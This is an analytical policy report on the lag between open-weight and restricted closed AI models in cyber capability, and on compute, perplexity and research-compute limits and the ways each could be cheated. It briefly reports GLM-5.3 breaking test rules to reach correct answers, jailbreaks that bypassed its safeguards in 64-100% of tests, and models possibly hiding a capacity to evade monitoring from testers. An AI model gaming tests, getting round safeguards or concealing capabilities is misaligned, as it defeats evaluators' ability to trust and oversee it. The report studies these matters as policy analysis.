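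Epoch AI's index also suggests that no open model had fully matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, although one had come very close at writing exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reported that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

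### Why the lags differ

Estimates of the lag published between October 2025 and December 2026 range from three to seven months, some for hacking and others for general capability. Epoch AI's general figures come from *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research. The December figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis.

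| Published | Source | Open model | What it was tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of leading models | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
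| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits | Almost 5 months, from the release dates |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

GLM-5.2 was three months further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, so task length seems to matter. In a long attack, failing one step may block all the later ones, and the model also has to keep track of its plan for hours. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. These are also easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them.

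It's harder to say whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The two groups used different tests and partly different models, so the disagreement may mean only that such estimates can be off by a couple of months.

Estimates of how far a single open model lags behind closed ones are uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, which puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the high end is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Averaging over many models gives a steadier estimate, but a government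 deciding how to respond to one particular model can't rely on the average.

The lag is also a poor guide to how long an open model will take to catch up with today's best closed one, because it is measured from the date when closed models passed the open model's present level. Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend, so open models had a wide gap to cross before they could match another leading closed model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months, yet Epoch's lag for it was no shorter than the longest that AISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Open models can therefore improve quickly without the lag shrinking, and the lag can then fall by months when one new model crosses the gap.

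All these figures are based on release dates, but companies have their models for some time before release. Anthropic had a working early version of Mythos Preview before April, and Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before August. If closed developers test their models for longer before release than open developers do, open developers are further behind in training than in release dates. The date the weights become public is the one that matters for keeping a skill from criminals. A government that can use a company's unreleased models may have the skill earlier, so a restriction aimed at China would have ended by mid-August at the latest.

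Restricted release can also make the measured lag look shorter, because comparisons like Raschka's leave out models reserved for selected customers. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the Mythos announcement in April, but 80 days after Fable 5 went on general sale in June.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, so the model may have caught up faster in security than in other areas. As with other models, benchmark tuning or distillation may have raised its scores more than its ability on unfamiliar software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke the rules in some of Irregular's separate tests to reach the right answer, so a score that counts only correct answers would overstate its skill. AISI, however, may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the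 best out of them.

A follower can come this close with far less compute. In Epoch's data, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 is level with Claude 3.7, which was released three months earlier. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train and Claude 3.7 took 3.3 × 10^25, about eight times as many. The higher estimate for Claude 3.7 given earlier would make the difference larger.

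### What the head start bought

Fasano and colleagues report that organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In public records, Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It expected these figures to grow, because flaws often enter the records some time after they are discovered.

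The surge doesn't show how much the model contributed. Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme, Daybreak. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Reports from companies that took part are mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. At that pace, the 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out would have allowed nearly seven years' worth of ordinary testing. These companies had privileged access and some of them sell security products, so they may not be neutral. The curl result suggests that software that had already been searched thoroughly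 with AI gained much less.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and there is much less evidence that this has happened. Epoch's review of the public evidence has no count of repairs to match the 10,000 flaws found. The rise in recorded flaws doesn't show how many customers are safe, since a flaw can be recorded as soon as an organisation knows about it.

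Some evidence suggests that the work was far from finished when the head start ended, after four months of searching with Mythos Preview. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 and its partners found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. This is Z.ai's own count, and Glasswing may also have found some of them.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw after its fix has been written but before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits against six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published fixes for the flaws involved, but users had not yet received them. Early access to Mythos Preview could help Mozilla find flaws sooner, but it could not by itself eliminate the delay in delivering fixes.

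Restricted access also put some defenders at a disadvantage. A small software company or a hospital outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own systems, and benefited only if its suppliers were taking part. Open models remove that disadvantage. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, and AISI points out that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone.

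### Was the restriction worth having?

By June, some commentators thought such restrictions were pointless. Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into security and less into guardrails and export bans. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Axios wrote that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that Aisle claimed to be outperforming Mythos in several tests.

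Anthropic never claimed that it could contain the skill for long. Its April announcement said that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release as a head start for defenders. Uren's point that the skill would spread anyway is a good objection to any plan that depends on the restriction lasting, but not much of one to what Anthropic did, since the company had assumed the same. The restriction also provided some of the time needed to follow his advice to improve security.

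A more serious objection is that Mythos Preview was never dangerous enough to need a head start. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put the odds at 50/50 that people had overstated its abilities.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further on 6 October. He wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little sign that much had changed. Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by that date. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than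 suddenly changed the level of danger.

Three weeks later, after a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" described what was coming, which he called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

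Lambert's original argument would have a gap even if nothing had happened in October. He used the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release in late August as evidence of what would have happened after a release in April. But by August the organisations in Glasswing had been finding flaws for almost five months, while an attacker in April would have faced software that nobody had checked in this way. The quiet could mean that the skill was never very dangerous, or that the head start prevented attacks. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to trace it to a particular model.

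The news from October doesn't settle the question in Anthropic's favour either. Much of it was about disclosed flaws, and disclosures should happen when defenders search harder. Lambert took a Wall Street Journal report of strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. There was also a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but that industry has a long history of thefts. These accounts don't show that GLM-5.3 caused the increase, and attackers may also have used closed models.

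The delay probably helped, because organisations found thousands of flaws during it and attackers without a comparable model had a harder time exploiting them. How much it helped depends on how many of those flaws companies had fixed, and users had patched, by the end of August. That number would be a better measure of the delay's value than another comparison of benchmark scores.

The same few months would probably help defenders less in biology, where no defence can reach everyone within weeks as a software update could. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. Like other leading open models, it also had weak safeguards. A company that restricted a model because of its biological skills would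 need to know what defenders could finish in five months, which is not long for most of the obvious defences, such as new vaccines or better outbreak surveillance.

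## Proposed limits designed not to expire

Anthropic expected its restriction on Mythos Preview to last only months, and the American and European thresholds become less effective each year they aren't updated. Two recent proposals try to set limits that would hold even as training takes less compute. Researchers at MIRI would cap training compute and ban research into more efficient methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much compute its training took.

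### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods.

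The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and let inspectors monitor them. A separate cap of 10^23 operations would apply to post-training, since a developer can add skills to a finished model. These rules would have allowed GPT-3 but banned DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

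Governments would enforce the caps by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in declared facilities where inspectors could check how the chips are used. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so an undeclared cluster of that size would need five years to reach the main cap.

The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. That includes work on more efficient training and on ways to train one model across many scattered machines.

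Without the research ban, the cap would soon stop working. If, for illustration, superintelligence would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, the cap is 10,000 times too low for anyone to build it legally. That margin would last four years if the compute requirement fell 10-fold a year, and a little over eight if it fell 3-fold a year. If the ban slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, the margin would last 35 years.

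Regulators could lower the cap each year instead, but it would soon apply to ordinary computers. After three years of tenfold cuts, the cap would be 10^21 operations. Training Chen's two-billion-parameter model took about 17 times that many operations, on consumer graphics cards, and cost less than $7,000. A government can monitor a few hundred data centres much more easily than every gaming computer.

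### How much compute an innovation takes

Research on efficiency also uses compute, so a strict enough cap might slow it without a separate ban. Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, had already tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

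About half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the measured efficiency gain since 2017, took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, including experiments on variations of the design. Reproducing GPT-2 now takes about as many operations and costs under $50.

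The two kinds of cap stop different work. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But innovations that use few operations may still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips, took almost no operations but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

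Innovations are taking more compute to develop. Among those that used a significant amount, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels could start to slow progress. The agreement's cap would stop less than these figures suggest, because it applies to each training run, whereas Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper.

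It is also unclear how much of the growth reflects need. Researchers at large companies use many chips because they have them, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner or run their hardware for longer. Barnett therefore thinks the study overstates how much a cap would block. But the study may also understate this, because published figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in a large model. The study also counts every innovation equally, so it can't show whether the blocked half contains most of the value.

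Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much, and that they probably need support from other measures such as laws. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, because rival states already have enough chips for algorithmic research.

### Objections to banning the research

The same result makes the ban hard to enforce. If half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, researchers could do similar work below the agreement's limit of 16, where nobody inspects the chips. Governments would have to watch people instead, by following what they publish, interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. This might work on large companies, whose projects involve hundreds of employees, but it would work much less well on a small group or a government that wanted to cheat. AI agents have already found ways to speed up nanochat's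 training, so inspectors would also have to consider what existing models were doing on permitted machines.

Secrecy makes this worse. A better training method can be a few pages of code, so a country could develop it quietly, without the test range that a missile needs, and use it only after leaving the agreement. Inspectors might also need to read training code that companies treat as trade secrets and armies treat as military secrets. A ban on publication would hide the evidence regulators need to set the cap, because researchers estimate the fall in the compute requirement mainly from public models.

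The restrictions would also hold back ordinary research, because methods that make training cheaper help hospitals, universities and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, performs a standard calculation faster and with less memory, which is useful to almost anyone who runs a language model. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay benefits as well as risks, and thinks some delay is justified. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. People who share MIRI's view will accept losing a great deal of research, but those who think the risk is small will object to banning useful science, and will expect some countries to break the ban anyway.

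Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but that new methods could weaken it and the political will did not yet exist. By their reasoning, the longer countries wait, the lower the cap must be. If the compute requirement has fallen 10-fold since they published the draft, a cap with the same effect would now have to be 10^23 operations.

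### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring the model itself. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: for each token, take the probability that the model gave it in advance, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. For a text of N tokens,

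log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in earlier sections. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the log-perplexity is 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.3, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

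He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first need a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, which is now a main way to check what it is doing. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The passage does not specify the numerical limits or the exact milestone.

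A limit of this kind allows for better pre-training methods automatically. In simplified form, a model's loss depends on compute as follows:

loss = E + A × (g × C)^−α

Here C is the training compute, E is the unavoidable loss, and A and α describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The factor g starts at 1 and measures how efficient the methods are. If a compute threshold fixes C, the loss keeps falling as g rises. A perplexity limit fixes the loss instead, so the permitted C must fall by the same factor that g rises.

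Suppose developers set a compute threshold and a perplexity limit today, both at the level of a run of 10^26 operations, and better methods then cut the compute requirement 10-fold. The compute threshold would then allow a model as capable as one that previously took 10^27 operations, while the perplexity limit would require a developer to stop at 10^25. Setting the perplexity limit doesn't require predicting how fast the compute requirement will fall, whereas writing an automatic formula for California's threshold would.

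The rate can also change suddenly. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new pace, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months instead of almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on.

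### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so the figure can't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 as an example. Their pre-training losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists two more OpenAI models.

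| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 but banned GPT-4.5, which is weaker by this index. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

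Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch AI's capability index from their release dates and their base models' log-perplexity. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of that pace would remain, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

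If this applied to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov isn't sure it does. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more money into reinforcement learning, which could speed up the remaining progress. On the other hand, some open-weight models probably improved by distilling stronger closed ones, and that source of progress would slow if the limit held the closed models back.

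### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

One objection is that the measure misses reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index, according to oaoage. Another objection is that a developer can alter the measurement by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The last is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than the pre-training it replaced.

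Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep working with outside evaluators. These three measures are more closely tied to the dangers that worry both companies, but they give developers more to argue about than a single number does. The ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to test because a model that has it might also hide it from testers.

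### How a developer could cheat

A perplexity limit would give companies a reason to make their base models look worse than they are, which is easier than the usual aim of making them look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable.

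An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder trick can also raise the measured log-perplexity substantially. Suppose a developer trains its model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token that never appears in real text. Every real token then gets nine-tenths of the probability it would have had, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.68 would appear to be at about 0.785. The model would still perform as well as before, because the developer can set the program that runs it to ignore the extra token.

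Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They are less sure what auditors should do about changes that might be honest. For example, a company could switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, or have a good reason to use data that makes the model do worse on the test text.

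Even honest companies can't directly compare their models' log-perplexities, because the models divide text into tokens differently. If two models find the same passage equally predictable, with a total loss of 9, a model that splits it into 10 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 12 has 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. Companies would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

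They worry more about progress that companies make but don't use. A company at the limit can keep developing better pre-training methods. If it breaks the promise a year later, or a spy steals the methods, whoever has them can jump ahead in a single training run. At a 10-fold yearly gain, a year's unused progress has the same effect as ten times as much compute. Post-training alone may also already be enough to turn existing base models into an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers. That AI could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

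Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because some delay is better than none and companies could amend a weak standard later. They would support it more strongly if it also limited research on pre-training methods. This addition is much the same as MIRI's, although a perplexity limit adjusts for better methods automatically.

### What inspectors would have to measure

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the compute used for research. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies publish how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and improving AI capabilities. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They would use the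 year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

Companies would log every job their chips run, and an outside auditor would check the logs. Dean and Larsen (2026) warn on the proposal's website that a company could mislabel capabilities research or run it on unreported chips, but claim that a thorough audit could keep the error to about 6%. Barnett's results suggest another weakness, which is that a company left with 15% of its compute could still run, many times over, every experiment on his list that fits on eight H100s.

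| Proposal | What inspectors measure | Who could cheat most easily |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Location and use of chips, size of training runs, research activity | A government with a secret data centre, or a small group doing banned research on a few chips |
| Perplexity limit | Base model's predictions on a shared text, training code and data | The developer, by making its base model look worse |
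| Cap on research compute | Logs of what each chip was doing | The developer, by mislabelling research or using outside chips |

Auditors can check compliance with a perplexity limit more easily than compliance with a treaty, because they only need access to a few companies' models. But a developer could submit an old base model and hide a better one, and the auditors would need records of the developer's chips to find out.

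The limit also binds only those who agree to it. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the closed ones, so open-weight developers who did not agree could reach the limit within months and then pass it. Others could pass it later, with less and less compute. If today's methods need 10^27 operations to reach the limit and the requirement falls 10-fold a year, four years from now a developer could reach it with 10^23. Sixteen H100s can do that in about six months, and even MIRI's agreement would not require anyone to declare them. The number in a perplexity limit may never go out of date, but enforcing it on everyone would eventually require either inspecting very small clusters or imposing the restrictions on research that the number was supposed to make unnecessary.

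## How to estimate the remaining useful life of a measure

Before estimating how long a measure will last, an analyst needs to write down which capability it should contain, which actors it should keep from getting that capability, how much those actors can spend, and every way they could get it. If any of these is vague, different readings can give very different estimates. For example, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview lasted less than five months if the capability was writing exploits, and longer if it was carrying out long attacks.

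The capability should be something a test can detect, such as building a working exploit for a known browser flaw in at least 10% of attempts. The estimate should specify the actors just as precisely. A measure meant to stop both a criminal gang and a foreign government will probably fail against the government first, so it needs a separate estimate for each.

### When an actor can afford the training

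Let K be today's cost of training a model with the capability, and B the actor's budget. Each year better methods and data divide the number of operations needed by a, a dollar buys h times as many operations, and the budget grows b-fold. After t years the training costs K/(a·h)^t and the actor has B·b^t to spend. The two are equal after

T = ln(K/B) / ln(a·h·b) years

This is a simple case of the model in Pilz and colleagues, and it assumes that a, h and b stay constant.

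Suppose the training costs $100 million today, a criminal group has a fixed budget of $1 million, and hardware improves 1.3-fold a year. The cost must then fall 100-fold. With Epoch AI's central estimate of 10-fold a year for a, the cost falls 13-fold a year, so T is ln(100)/ln(13), or 1.8 years. The table also gives the result at either end of Epoch AI's 80% interval and when one of the other inputs changes.

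| Yearly fall in compute requirement (a) | Basic example | No newer chips (h = 1) | Budget doubles yearly (b = 2) | Budget of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.8 years | 6.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 50-fold | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

If everything else in the basic example is right, there is about an 80% chance that the group will first be able to afford the training between 1.1 and 4.8 years from now. Most of that uncertainty comes from a. Even underestimating the budget tenfold changes the answer by only 0.9 years at the central rate.

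The third column shows how little a chip control adds against this actor if methods improve quickly. Keeping the group on today's chips delays it by almost two years if the compute requirement falls 2-fold a year, but by only about two months if it falls 10-fold.

The estimate for a law with a compute threshold doesn't depend on prices or budgets. If a capability first took C operations, the threshold is θ, and the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, a developer can train a model with the capability below the threshold after ln(C/θ)/ln(a) years. For example, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after 3.3 years if a is 2, 1.0 year if a is 10, or 0.6 years if a is 50.

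### If the rate itself changes

The pace of AI progress has changed before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capability index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index tracks progress at the frontier, so this is only indirect evidence about the compute requirement, but it suggests that extending one rate for years is risky.

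The rate may rise again if AI automates research. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early, and that developers can use a better training method in their next run.

Suppose that ln(a·h) starts at ln(13), as in the central case, and grows steadily so that it has doubled after one year. The logarithm of the total fall in cost after t years is then

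ln(13) × (t + t²/2)

This reaches ln(100) after 1.1 years instead of 1.8. This kind of acceleration turns an estimate of T years into √(1 + 2T) − 1. It shortens longer estimates more, so 4.8 years becomes 2.3, while 1.1 years becomes 0.8.

The assumption is strong, since the cost would be falling 169-fold a year by the end of the first year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects automated research to speed up progress but doubts that the speedup would be extreme, because new methods may need ever larger training runs to show their benefits. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year once AI has automated the research. At that rate, the criminal group would need less than five months.

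The rate can also fall, as scale-dependent methods suggest it should for an old capability. If ln(a·h) halved after the first year, the central estimate would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 years. An analyst can't rule out either change, so a sensible estimate would include both.

### The shortest route decides

Training a model from scratch is usually the slowest way to get a capability. The criminal group could also download an open-weight model that has it, distil a model from the outputs of one that has it, steal the weights, or trick a closed model into helping. The measure stops working as soon as one route succeeds:

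useful life = the shortest of T(training), T(open release), T(distillation), T(theft) and T(misuse of a closed model)

Averaging these times would greatly overestimate the measure's remaining life. Even the shortest central estimate tends to be too long when several routes are uncertain. If three independent routes each have a one-in-three chance of opening within a year, the chance that at least one will open is 70%. Real routes aren't fully independent, because a published training method can help with several of them, so the true chance could be lower.

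The open-weight route is often the shortest because its timing depends on the developer's budget rather than the user's. CNAS points out that once training is cheap enough, an actor willing to publish the model can afford to train it. Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, cost $600,000 to train. Suppose a company willing to publish its weights has $25 million to spend on the capability that now costs $100 million to train. At the central rate, it can afford the training in six and a half months, and the criminal group can then download the model for free.

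The group wouldn't have much trouble getting around the model's safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to CNAS, someone made a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its restrictions with only 19 hours of training.

For this route, an analyst can start from the lag between open and closed models instead of training costs, although the lag doesn't show when open models will match today's best closed model. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind in June, when the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60.

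Dividing the gap in scores by the speed at which open models improve gives a better forecast. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points on its index. According to Ivanov's analysis, the best open models were improving by about 13 points a year. At that rate, they would need about seven months to reach the closed models' current level. For the earlier period, when Epoch AI measured a three-month lag and a 7-point gap, the same calculation gives a little over six months. Both forecasts are about twice as long as the measured lag.

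The lag also depends on who the measure should stop and what it should stop them doing. For a Chinese developer, the estimate can use Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. An actor with only a gaming computer must wait for a model small enough to run on it, which Epoch AI found takes up to a year after the best models reach the same level. Open models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, which suggests that a lag measured on text or code may not apply to a skill that needs vision.

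Restricted access can delay distillation, but general sale makes it much harder to block. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic at first made Fable 5 pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected that this misled users and hampered open research. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June. Visible safeguards are fairer to honest users, but they let would-be distillers see which requests to change.

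Theft is the hardest route to put a date on. Scher and Thiergart warn that securing weights against the most capable governments could take many years. Until a company has that security, an analyst should assume that theft could at any time end a measure aimed at such a government. Theft by a small criminal group is less likely, and an open release may well come first.

### How past estimates turned out

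CNAS's March 2024 cost forecast was about right for that year, or a little cautious. It predicted that training a model as good as GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024, down from $50 million in 2022, and $250,000 by 2026. The formula above reproduces both predictions with a = 2.7 and h = 1.4, the rates CNAS used. In December 2024 DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million in chip time, and Amodei judged it close to American models that were newer than GPT-4. The 2026 prediction is harder to check because many small models learned from larger ones and their developers rarely publish the cost.

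An earlier example is consistent with a slow rate. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price two years later. If so, the cost fell 3.2-fold a year. An analyst using today's central rate of 13-fold a year would have expected the same tenfold fall in eleven months.

The decline has been faster among more recent models. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. In January 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. The compute used to reach that level had fallen 86-fold in less than seven months. The formula would have given 1.9 years for that fall at 10-fold a year, and 1.1 years even at 50-fold. A model below the European Union's threshold now matched one well above California's.

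CNAS had expected the required compute to fall a hundredfold between 2024 and 2028. But much of the difference between that forecast and the observed fall comes from starting with Grok 4, an inefficient outlier. Between GPT-5, which used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5, compute fell 11-fold in just under six months. A rate of 50-fold a year would have predicted seven and a half months for that fall, which is a tolerable forecast.

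K should be based on the known run that reached the capability with the least compute, whoever did it. Using the leader's compute instead can make a measure look safe for a year or more after an efficient competitor could already get around it. However, Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", so the fall in compute could be several times smaller or larger than it looks.

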